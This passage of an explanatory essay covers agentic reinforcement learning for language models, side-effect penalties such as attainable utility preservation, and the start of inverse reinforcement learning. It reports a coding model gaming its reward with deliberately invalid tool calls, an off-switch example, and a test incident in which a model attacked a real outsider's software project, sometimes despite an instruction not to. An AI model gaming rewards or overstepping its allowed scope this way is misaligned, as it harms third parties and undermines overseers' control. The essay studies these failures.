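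The algorithm behind InstructGPT took its baseline from a value network, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, is typically as large as the policy itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's success made popular, avoids that expense by comparing the rollouts for one task with one another. In place of R − b it uses an advantage, the rollout's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

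Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose four attempts to fix the calendar score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of every command in the two successful attempts and lowers it for every command in the other two. If only one of the four had succeeded, its advantage would be +1.73 and each failure's would be −0.58. A single success among 64 attempts would get +7.9, so a rare success has a large effect on the update.

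GRPO also limits the size of each update. If the limit is 20 percent, a token gets no further credit once its probability has moved by that much in the favoured direction. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for multi-step tasks, which assigns the final reward to every action in the rollout and adds a drift penalty like the one in RLHF.

If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Several people Barber and Denain consulted therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model solves a task about 70 percent of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.

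### From one step to many

Zhang and colleagues describe agentic RL as a partially observable Markov decision process, whereas RLHF has a single step. The state changes at each step with probabilities P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the model receives only an observation of that state. For example, a command that deletes old files might return one line of output without listing which ones it deleted. Actions are either plain text, which doesn't change the environment, or tool calls, which fetch information or change something.

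The quantity to maximise is the average of the return from the first section:

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here R is a reward for completing the task, perhaps with smaller rewards for progress, and is zero at all other steps. Xue and colleagues set γ to 1 because the environment usually gives a reward only at the end.

This alters the vase problem a little. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route through the vase was worth about 10 points more than the detour. With no discounting, the gap falls to 2, the penalty for two extra steps. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, both routes earn the same reward. But the detour has more steps at which the agent can fail, and if it fails slightly more often, training will favour the route through the vase.

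### The scale of the training

AI laboratories publish little about how much compute they use for RL, and Epoch AI describes the data on its growth as thin. Cursor, which makes a code editor and a coding model called Composer, is one of the more open companies. It scaled up reinforcement learning more than twentyfold for Composer 1.5, released in February 2026. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and kept selecting and creating harder ones during the run because the model had begun to solve most of the existing tasks.

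Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over a year. They put OpenAI's 2026 computing budget for all research and development, not just RL, at around $19 billion. The same number of calculations also costs more in RL than in pretraining, because the model spends much of the time writing rollouts, which uses the chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak capacity, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining.

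The number of sandboxes is easier to find. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which a single job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes at once. One unit of the platform serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with about 380,000 running at the same time at peak. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports creating more than 100,000 while training and evaluating one model. Many of these sandboxes may be copies for the same task, so the number of distinct tasks is smaller.

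A hard task for Composer 2 can take hundreds of tool calls. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* extended a trend of fivefold annual growth and projected that transcripts would reach about half a million tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, 64 rollouts of that length cost $480, or $2,400 if developers use the task in five training runs. Mechanize sells environments and was arguing for expensive ones, so its figure may be too high. The people Barber and Denain consulted mostly put the price of creating a task between $200 and $2,000.

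### The six conditions again

Training of this kind differs from RLHF on some of the six conditions and leaves others as they were.

| Condition | Model tuned with RLHF | Model trained by agentic RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Designer-written reward | Partly | Yes |
| 2. Lasting environment, many steps | No | Yes, within a rollout |
| 3. Q-values or environment model | Partly | A simulator, but often no Q-values |
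| 4. Learning while acting | During tuning only | During training, and in a few products after release |
| 5. Little knowledge of norms | No | No |
| 6. Pursuit of reward | Researchers disagree | Researchers disagree |

In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown presented Stephen McAleer's view that heavy RL makes models much more goal-oriented, but doubted that this creates a fundamentally different problem.

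### A reward that designers can edit

Designers write the check, and they can add terms to it. Cursor did so repeatedly. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reward has terms for coding style and communication, and a penalty for to-do items that the model creates and leaves unfinished. The team watched for new habits during training and sometimes added a term to deal with them. It also charged for effort, combining tokens, tool calls and turns into one quantity x:

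C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

With k = 1 and q = 2, for instance, this equals x/(1 + x). The first unit of effort is then penalized by 0.5 and the tenth by about 0.009, which encourages finishing easy tasks quickly and working longer on hard ones.

The early proposals needed this ability to penalise what happens over a whole episode, although Cursor's formula measures effort, not damage. Once someone had defined damage, a penalty for it would be no harder to add, because training now includes a small environment in which to measure it.

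Comparing rollouts with one another limits what such a penalty can do. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.3 whenever an attempt to fix the calendar deletes the program's log files. If all four attempts delete them, the scores become 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7, but the penalty cancels out and the advantages are still +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first attempt deletes the logs, its advantage falls to +0.63, while the other successful attempt gets +1.31, so training begins to favour fixing the calendar without deleting the logs.

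The penalty therefore works only if the model sometimes avoids the damage without being told to. The vase robot made random moves that would occasionally take it through the bottom row. A language model's attempts vary because it samples its words, and if it deletes the logs 99 times in 100, only about 4 percent of groups of four will contain an attempt that keeps them. Larger groups help, as would instructing the model to be careful in a few rollouts.

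Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different problem. If four attempts all succeed and one loses 0.01 for clumsy style, that attempt's advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had failed and the other three had succeeded. Cursor dropped the division for this reason. Amplifying small penalties could be useful to a designer who cares about the logs, but it would magnify a badly chosen penalty just as much.

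### Actions with lasting effects

A sandbox keeps its state for as long as it exists. In DeepSeek's platform, file edits, installed software and running services persist from one command to the next, so a model that deletes a file at step 10 may need it at step 200. The sandbox disappears when the rollout ends. The robot's grid also returned to its starting position after every episode, so agentic RL closely resembles the older setting in this respect.

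Agents can also damage the systems they train on. Huang and colleagues warn that agents may corrupt file systems, exhaust resources, interfere with system components or disrupt other rollouts on the same machine. DeepSeek contains the damage with isolation and access rules, such as allowing downloads from one software library but not another. These measures protect the training cluster but don't train the model to avoid causing damage.

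The grading procedure in *Sandman* may even keep such damage from affecting the reward, because only the patch moves to the clean sandbox. If the model stopped a database or deleted files outside the repository while fixing the calendar, the grading sandbox still has an intact copy of both, and the tests pass. The clean copy makes grading more reliable, but it also means that side effects outside the patch do not lower the reward. A designer who wanted to penalise them would have to inspect the original sandbox before the trainer discards it.

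### Missing Q-values

The mean score in GRPO is a crude estimate of value. In the calendar example, 0.5 estimates the chance of success from the start of the task. It doesn't measure the model's chance halfway through, or whether a particular command improved that chance. A sensible command in a failed rollout gets the same −1 as the mistake that ruined it. Zhang and colleagues call this problem of assigning credit over long tasks largely unsolved, though some newer methods estimate an advantage for each turn.

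A typical training run therefore doesn't provide the Q-values for a formula that needs one for each action. Developers could restore a value network, but they would have to train a network about as large as the model itself. Zhang and colleagues also describe systems that train a separate value function to guide a search through possible plans. In both cases, the network would estimate success at the task it was trained on. Some safety proposals require estimates of how well the agent could do at other tasks, which would take further training.

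The sandbox offers another way, because it is a working simulator of the environment. *InfiX-V1* already saves the state of the sandbox and the agent when a rollout has to wait for an update. In principle, a trainer could copy that state, try a command, run many continuations and average their scores. At Mechanize's prices, 64 continuations of half a million tokens each would cost $480 per command, and a rollout may contain hundreds of commands. This might be affordable for an experiment, but hardly for every step of a training run.

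### Learning from live use

During training, the model learns as it acts. Cursor's system can even replace the weights in the middle of a rollout, so the model that finishes a task may differ slightly from the one that started it. After release, weights usually stay fixed, though two of Cursor's products are exceptions.

One is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and it trains the model on which suggestions people accept. Releasing a new version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours, which Cursor considered fast for the industry. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. But each suggestion is a single decision, so Tab is closer to the one-step problem of RLHF than to a long task.

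Composer is the more important case, because it runs commands and edits whole projects. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. It uses real users because people are much harder to simulate than computers. When Cursor compared versions on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

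Composer also learned behaviors that Cursor didn't want. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward, so Cursor began counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The team noticed the rate of edits falling and changed the reward function.

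The model learns in batches, so its weights don't change during a session. But what a user does in the morning can affect the model that other users get that evening, which makes proposals about learning during use relevant here. The environment also lasts longer than a sandbox, because no trainer resets a customer's project. The reward captures little of the lasting effect on that project, since most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit and a fault that surfaces a month later would come too late to affect it.

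### Knowledge from pretraining

Agentic RL starts from a pretrained model, as in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026), because GRPO could not train a network with random weights. Such a network would never fix the calendar, so all four attempts in every group would score 0, every advantage would be zero, and the weights would not change. Lambert notes that RL for reasoning seems to have become viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that a model must already be quite capable before RL begins.

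More pretraining also seems to improve the results of later RL. Cursor gave three versions of a smaller model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then the same RL training. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining earned more reward in RL. The experiment compared only three versions and concerned knowledge of code rather than of people. Still, it gives developers a commercial reason to keep pretraining, from which models learn human norms, so they seem unlikely to return to training agents from scratch with RL in the near future.

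It is less clear how far RL moves a model from what it learned by imitation. Some researchers think RL mostly makes the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, its average score should rise while its best score over many attempts stays flat. Both scores rose for Composer 2, which Cursor takes as a sign that the model learned new solutions as well as becoming more reliable. This evidence is only suggestive, because a solution the original model would have found once in a million attempts would look new in any test of ordinary size.

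RL can also override habits that a model learned by imitation. Composer 2 started from a model trained on an enormous amount of ordinary code, in which comments are short and explain the program. During RL, it began to fill comments with long stretches of its own reasoning. Cursor adjusted the reward in response to this and other habits.

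## Impact measures: penalising side effects

Developers who train language models in sandboxes can again subtract a penalty for damage from the reward, but they first have to define damage. An impact measure is a formula that defines it without listing everything that might break. The formula estimates how much an action changes the world, or changes what can be achieved in it, and the agent loses reward in proportion to that estimate.

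Such a formula should still let the agent do its job. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the vase with an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking an egg are both irreversible, but a robot can cross a room without breaking the vase, and nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid the omelette, however much someone wanted it. Krakovna and her team at DeepMind therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

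total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few points gained by walking through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

### Relative reachability

One candidate for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. The reachability of state y from state x is

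R(x; y) = max E[ γᴺ ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y and the maximum is over policies. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. This discount factor is separate from the one for rewards. If it equals 1, reachability is just the probability of ever arriving.

A penalty for making the baseline unreachable has an obvious fault. It reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase loses nothing by breaking ninety-nine more. Relative reachability avoids this by considering every possible state x:

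d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

|S| is the number of states. The formula averages how much harder each state has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline, and counts gains as zero.

The six-cell grid has 11 states: five with the vase whole and the robot in one of the other cells, and six with the vase broken. If the goal is an ordinary cell that doesn't end the episode, the robot can reach all 11 states at the start. Once it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the five states with a whole vase, so without discounting the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. Moving down into the bottom row incurs no penalty, because the robot can move back up. The direct route was worth about 10.1 points more than the detour, so if the robot is penalised once, any β above about 22 makes it go around the vase, without the designer having to mention vases.

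### The choice of baseline

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but this gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But suppose a robot gets a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. In the baseline, the vase breaks, so the robot is penalised for as long as the rescued vase stays whole. Its best policy is to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

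*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that avoids both problems. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalised once for each effect and has no reason to undo it later. Some effects are delayed, however. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase might break two steps later, when the baseline already includes the broken vase. Both teams therefore also simulate several further steps of inaction, once after the action and once after doing nothing, and compare the results.

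### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability requires an estimate for every pair of states and treats all states as equally worth reaching. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses a set of auxiliary goals instead. The designer picks several auxiliary reward functions, which may be random, and the agent learns Q-values for each of them. With ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are:

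Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the size of the auxiliary rewards. The weight λ roughly reflects how much the designer distrusts the main reward R.

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, to arrange flowers in the vase and to switch off a lamp. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer arrange the flowers, but it can still switch off the lamp. The detour takes the robot slightly further from the flowers.

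| Action | Reward | Auxiliary Q-values | Penalty | Penalty ÷ 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 1.0 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.294 |
| Take the detour | 0.9 | 0.85 and 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.029 |

The scale is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Breaking the vase scores 1.0 − 0.294λ and the detour scores 0.9 − 0.029λ, so the detour scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.38. At λ = 0.67, the weight in most of Turner and colleagues' experiments, the detour scores 0.88 and breaking the vase scores 0.80. Doing nothing becomes the best choice only when λ exceeds about 31.

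This wide range is useful to a designer who doesn't know about the vase. The designer can start with a λ so high that the robot stands still and lower it until the robot does something useful. The robot would start taking the detour long before λ was low enough for it to break the vase. The range was narrower on Turner and colleagues' grids, where reaching the goal ended the episode and so reduced every auxiliary Q-value to zero. The penalty then equalled the whole scale, so the goal was worth 1 − λ, and no agent with λ above 1 ever finished.

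AUP can work even if the designer's true goal isn't among the auxiliary ones, because goals are correlated. Spilled paint hinders any goal that requires a clean floor, and broken machinery hinders making any kind of widget. An agent that preserves its ability to do many arbitrary things will therefore often preserve its ability to do what the designer really wanted.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses. If an action raised the first Q-value from 0.9 to 1.4, it would receive the same penalty as breaking the vase. Penalising gains matters when people want to switch the robot off and correct it, even though nobody minds a more capable robot as such. A robot that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty for losses alone would miss this.

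### Tests on small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested each combination of baseline and measure with a Q-learning agent, running it for 10,000 episodes with each of 20 random seeds. They scaled the hidden performance score so that 1 was the best behaviour and 0 the unsafe one. In the grid where the short route pushes a box into a corner, an agent with no penalty and one penalised for making the baseline unreachable both scored 0. Relative reachability and AUP scored close to 1 with every baseline. In the sushi grid, both scored 0 with the starting state as baseline and nearly 1 with the others. The stepwise baseline was the only one with which both measures prevented the unsafe behaviour in all three main grids, with or without discounting of reachability.

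However, for each penalty and grid, the team tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best hidden performance. A designer who could measure hidden performance would hardly need an impact measure, so the results show that a good value of β exists, but not that a designer could find it.

Turner and colleagues used five grids and 30 random auxiliary rewards. Their agent learned the auxiliary Q-values over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000. The full version of AUP had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead.

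| Desired behaviour | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP without a model | Full AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the box out of the corner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid bumping into a person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the off-switch working | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rescue a vase without putting it back | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leave a moving pallet alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

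The version without a model failed on the off-switch because it compared actions only one step ahead. Suppose the single auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. Full AUP avoided this error by using a model to simulate continued inaction.

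Relative reachability did worse mainly because it used the older baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their design choices. Random goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough on the box grid.

### SafeLife

These grids had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent walks around, creating and destroying cells. It earns three points for each living cell it adds to a marked area and one for each red cell it removes. Green patterns don't affect the score, but they are fragile and often in the way.

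Even measuring side effects is hard in such a world. Some levels contain "spawners" that create cells at random, so there is no single state that would have existed without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore sample 1,000 successive states after the agent has finished and 1,000 from a copy of the level in which it never acted. They calculate how far the green cells would have to move, on average, to turn one pattern into the other. They use this measure only for testing, because training on it would only teach an agent to protect green cells.

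Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife. SafeLife has billions of states, so learning Q-values for a random reward would have taken far too long. The agent instead moved at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to summarise each view of the board in a single number. This number became the only auxiliary reward, regardless of what it represented. A second network then learned Q-values for it over a million steps. Finally, the agent trained for 3.9 million steps on the usual reward minus the AUP penalty. They compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

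| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns near random spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The team also tested a crude penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. On the static boards, the agent often caused fewer side effects with this penalty than with AUP, but it earned less reward. Near the spawners, it usually earned no reward because it wandered erratically. AUP's advantage was therefore clearest on boards that changed by themselves, where a simple comparison with the starting state is least useful.

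AUP worked to some extent on the kind of agent it was meant for, which counts against the view that it was broken from the start. But in SafeLife it left between a quarter and three quarters of the damage, which is far too much if the damage is something like a deleted customer database. With a large λ, the agent stopped moving. The penalty also didn't protect anything during training, so an agent that trained on real equipment could have wrecked it before learning to be careful.

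### The objections of 2019

In 2019, Turner asked on LessWrong why people were pessimistic about impact measures. People replied with more specific objections than Habryka's general doubt, none of which involved language models.

One problem with attainable utility preservation (AUP) was that in the real world it would mainly protect arrangements of air. Almost everything an agent does moves air molecules, and most random goals would amount to preferences about such details. An agent that cannot perceive molecules avoids this problem, but it may also be unable to perceive a poisonous gas, which matters a lot to people.

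A related objection was that small actions have enormous consequences. Someone who takes a different route to work may change who meets whom, and eventually which children are born. People deal with this by holding one another responsible only for effects they could have foreseen. But if a penalty covered only predictable effects, the agent would have a reason to cause its effects in unpredictable ways.

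Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued that it would be hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the agent useful all at once. Research had concentrated on the first two aims, and he expected that achieving them would make agents much less useful. According to another reply, a penalty weak enough to let an agent invent a better widget might prevent catastrophes but still allow plenty of ordinary harm.

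Other replies questioned whether the approach simplified anything. The measure was supposed to work without detailed knowledge of human values, but a designer needs much of that knowledge to decide which changes matter, and could put it directly into the reward instead. The best answer is that the auxiliary goals only need to be easier to choose than a complete account of human values. They could be a broad sample of things people care about. Turner and colleagues also mention a method that infers what matters from the starting state. If a room still contains an intact vase, for example, people have presumably been walking around it.

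AUP did well near the spawners in SafeLife, which gives some reassurance about unpredictable worlds. SafeLife is a weak test of the objection about irrelevant effects, because its board of coloured cells leaves out details such as air. Pretraining is more relevant to this objection. A language model has learned which changes people notice and mind, and AUP's random goals did not encode that knowledge. But if the model also acts on it, the penalty is unnecessary.

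The two main proponents came to share some of the pessimism. About two years before he finished his doctorate, Turner broadly agreed that impact measures might not be used as he had hoped, though he thought the research had produced interesting theory and results. Krakovna later replied to his account of those years that impact measures were not very useful for alignment except in clarifying concepts, and that she too had moved on, though she did not attribute this to language models.

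### The formula on a language-model agent

A developer who wanted to use AUP to train the model that fixes the calendar program without deleting log files would need Q-values for every auxiliary goal, but the usual training method has no value network even for the main task. Random goals would not help, because a one-kilobyte file can have about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different contents, and a random score for each would be unrelated to whether the file was still usable. Relative reachability is even less practical because it compares every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues called its exact form intractable beyond gridworlds.

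The developer would have to choose meaningful goals, such as reading last month's logs, restoring the database from a backup or running the previous version of the program. Turner and colleagues imagined something similar in 2019. A factory robot could first learn to handle vases, to clean and to make widgets, and the Q-values from those tasks could then restrain it in a more ambitious job. Developers of language models already train on thousands of tasks that could serve as goals, but they lack an estimate, at each step, of how well the model could still do them.

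It is also unclear what "doing nothing" would mean. On a grid, it is one of five actions. A language-model agent could write nothing, go on reasoning without calling a tool, wait, or end the attempt, and these have different consequences. If the agent is halfway through moving customer records to a new database, stopping may leave both databases unusable. Finishing the job is a large change compared with stopping, so it would incur a large penalty, while deleting a table that was about to become useless anyway would incur a small one.

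Krakovna and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty with cars. On a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so an agent judged against that baseline would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. They suggested a more sensible default, such as following the road, but found it hard to define one that would suit every task. Wainwright and Eckersley add that an agent might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action.

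Training in a sandbox makes this easier. Little happens there except what the agent does, so the starting state is a reasonable baseline. A trainer could keep an untouched copy of the sandbox and check both after each rollout to see whether the logs were still readable and the backup still worked. This would take much less computation than a comparison at every command and would need no Q-values, but it would require a list of things to check, and impact measures were meant to avoid needing such a list. After release, colleagues edit the same files and customers place orders, so the starting state becomes a bad baseline again.

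The agent also sees only part of the state, and a Q-value estimated from a command's output cannot reflect the loss of a file the agent never knew about. The trainer can inspect the whole sandbox and calculate a better penalty, but the agent must then learn from penalties whose cause it can't see. Neither sees the effects of an email, a payment or a change to a stranger's software.

### Understanding and acting

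Turner argued in 2024 that a robot that understood a request to clean a room would not break a vase just to finish sooner. If that is right, many of these difficulties would not matter.

An incident in July 2026 tests this idea. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring the cybersecurity skills of several models, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how the model attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

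Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools, so nothing could reach the real internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued to attack in every run they observed, even with all 16. Of the seven models they tested this way, six frequently attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

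This differs from the failure on the box grid, where Gallego's models could not tell that a box in a corner was a loss to anyone. Mythos 5 had the relevant information and could draw the right conclusion from it, but while working on the task it often argued on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. Across all the models that attacked, many attacks involved no explicit reasoning about harm. Turner was probably right that such a model will not misread a request as a robot of 2016 might, but a model that understands a request may still cause harm when doing so helps it finish a difficult task.

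The comparison with the vase is imperfect. The model's task was to break into computers, so attacking someone was much closer to its assigned work than breaking a vase is to cleaning. Also, the model's answer to a separate question shows what it can judge, which may differ from what it considered while working. The gap also depended on the question's wording, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, though Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test.

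The same pattern appeared in other security incidents that Anthropic investigated. Anthropic called the problem recklessness, "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task", which also fairly describes the robot's behaviour in the vase example.

Turner had suggested that people might simply ask an agent to check with them first. The closest test in the replays was an instruction in the summary not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction worked far better than any amount of information about the maintainer, but a 12 percent failure rate is too high for attacks on strangers. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would normally come from the user or the system prompt, which might make them more effective.

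AUP would probably not have done better. In principle, it penalises an agent for gaining access to other people's systems, because access increases what the agent can do. But the agent's assignment was also to gain access, and the formula cannot distinguish the simulated network from the real project. A penalty large enough to prevent the attack might also have prevented the legitimate work, which is the loss of usefulness that Shah expected. The designer could choose auxiliary goals that involve only outside systems, but would then have to specify by hand which systems were part of the task.

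### Labels, blocks and estimates of ability

In current safeguards, people mostly set that boundary by hand. Since 2025, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has let suppliers label their tools as read-only or potentially destructive. A program between the model and the tool can then block a destructive call or hold it until a person approves. This requires no Q-values or baseline, and it works on a model whose weights are fixed.

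However, the damage a tool does depends on the situation, which its label doesn't describe. The same tool may harmlessly delete a temporary file or destroy the only copy of a contract. A tool that runs arbitrary commands can do almost anything, so it must always be labelled "destructive", and a person who must approve every command soon stops reading them. Labels can also miss harm done through ordinary actions, such as proposing a change to a public software project. Anyone can make such a proposal, and it is easy to withdraw.

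Blocks can cover more than a single tool. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend test environments in which a model could not act outside the intended scope even if it tried, and AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Cutting off the internet is a blunt impact measure. It protects everything outside the sandbox regardless of what the model understands, but it won't work for an agent that has to book flights online.

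Another line of work estimates how much an agent can bring about. It usually measures this as empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can carry about the future state. Empowerment is high when the agent can reliably produce many different outcomes. Researchers have recently begun to estimate it for language-model agents from records of their interactions, chiefly to measure the agents' capabilities. These estimates could help a developer notice an agent that has acquired more access than it needs. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues described a weakness in using empowerment to penalise side effects. If an agent destroys one option and creates another, its empowerment may stay the same, so it could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase without being penalised.

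*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) descends more directly from AUP. It keeps AUP's comparison with a baseline action but replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scores.

In 2024, Turner suggested combining AUP with value heads, which are small extra output layers that let a language model predict a score instead of the next word. He gave no design, but several heads could estimate the model's chance of completing auxiliary tasks, such as restoring the backup or reading the logs, from its current state. Before a tool call, the system would compare the estimates for making the call with those for waiting. Training could then reward the model for checking with its user whenever the difference was large.

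This would still require suitable auxiliary tasks, a definition of waiting, and many rollouts to train the heads. But the estimates could be much rougher than those in the original formula. An error in an AUP penalty can train the agent to put a vase back on a conveyor belt or to stop moving, whereas a false alarm here means the user has to answer one unnecessary question. Missed alarms would still be dangerous, especially for effects the model cannot observe.

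## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring goals from behaviour

Researchers designed impact measures to protect what people care about without first finding out what that is. With inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), they try to find out by having a program observe someone's behaviour and infer a reward that would explain it. If this worked for people in general, nobody would have to list everything a robot could break.

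### Rewards that explain behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The program knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and a policy, which it takes to be optimal. It has to find a reward function under which that policy really is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition that Ng and Russell proved such a reward must meet:

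(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every other action a

R lists the reward of each state. P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and Pₐ contains them for the alternative action. (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the policy collects starting from that state. So the condition requires that no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states than the observed action does.

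A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition. Every state then has a value of zero, so the left side is zero whatever the policy does. No action earns more reward than any other, so any behaviour counts as optimal.

Other rewards are more plausible but just as hard to rule out. Suppose a person crossing the six-cell grid always walks around the vase. With the numbers from the first section, any penalty above about 10.1 for breaking the vase would explain this. So would the same penalty for standing in the middle cell, perhaps because of a cold draught. Watching the person in a second room, with the vase somewhere else, would show which explanation is right. Doubling every reward would also be undetectable from the person's behaviour, but this ambiguity is harmless because the same actions remain best.

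Ng and Russell chose among the candidate rewards using two rules that they recognised were only heuristics. They looked for the reward that makes the observed action better than the next best one by the widest margin, which excludes a reward of zero everywhere, and they preferred small rewards that are zero in most states. Linear programming can then find the answer efficiently. Ng and Russell also recognised that real experts seldom act optimally.

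### The maximum-entropy version

If the person walks around the vase nine times and cuts through once, no reward makes all ten walks optimal unless the two routes are worth exactly the same. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the perfect planner with a noisy one. They describe each path by its features, such as its length and the number of turns, and require the model's average features to match those of the observed paths. Many probability distributions do that. They pick the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the match requires:

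P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the odds of a path by about 2.7.

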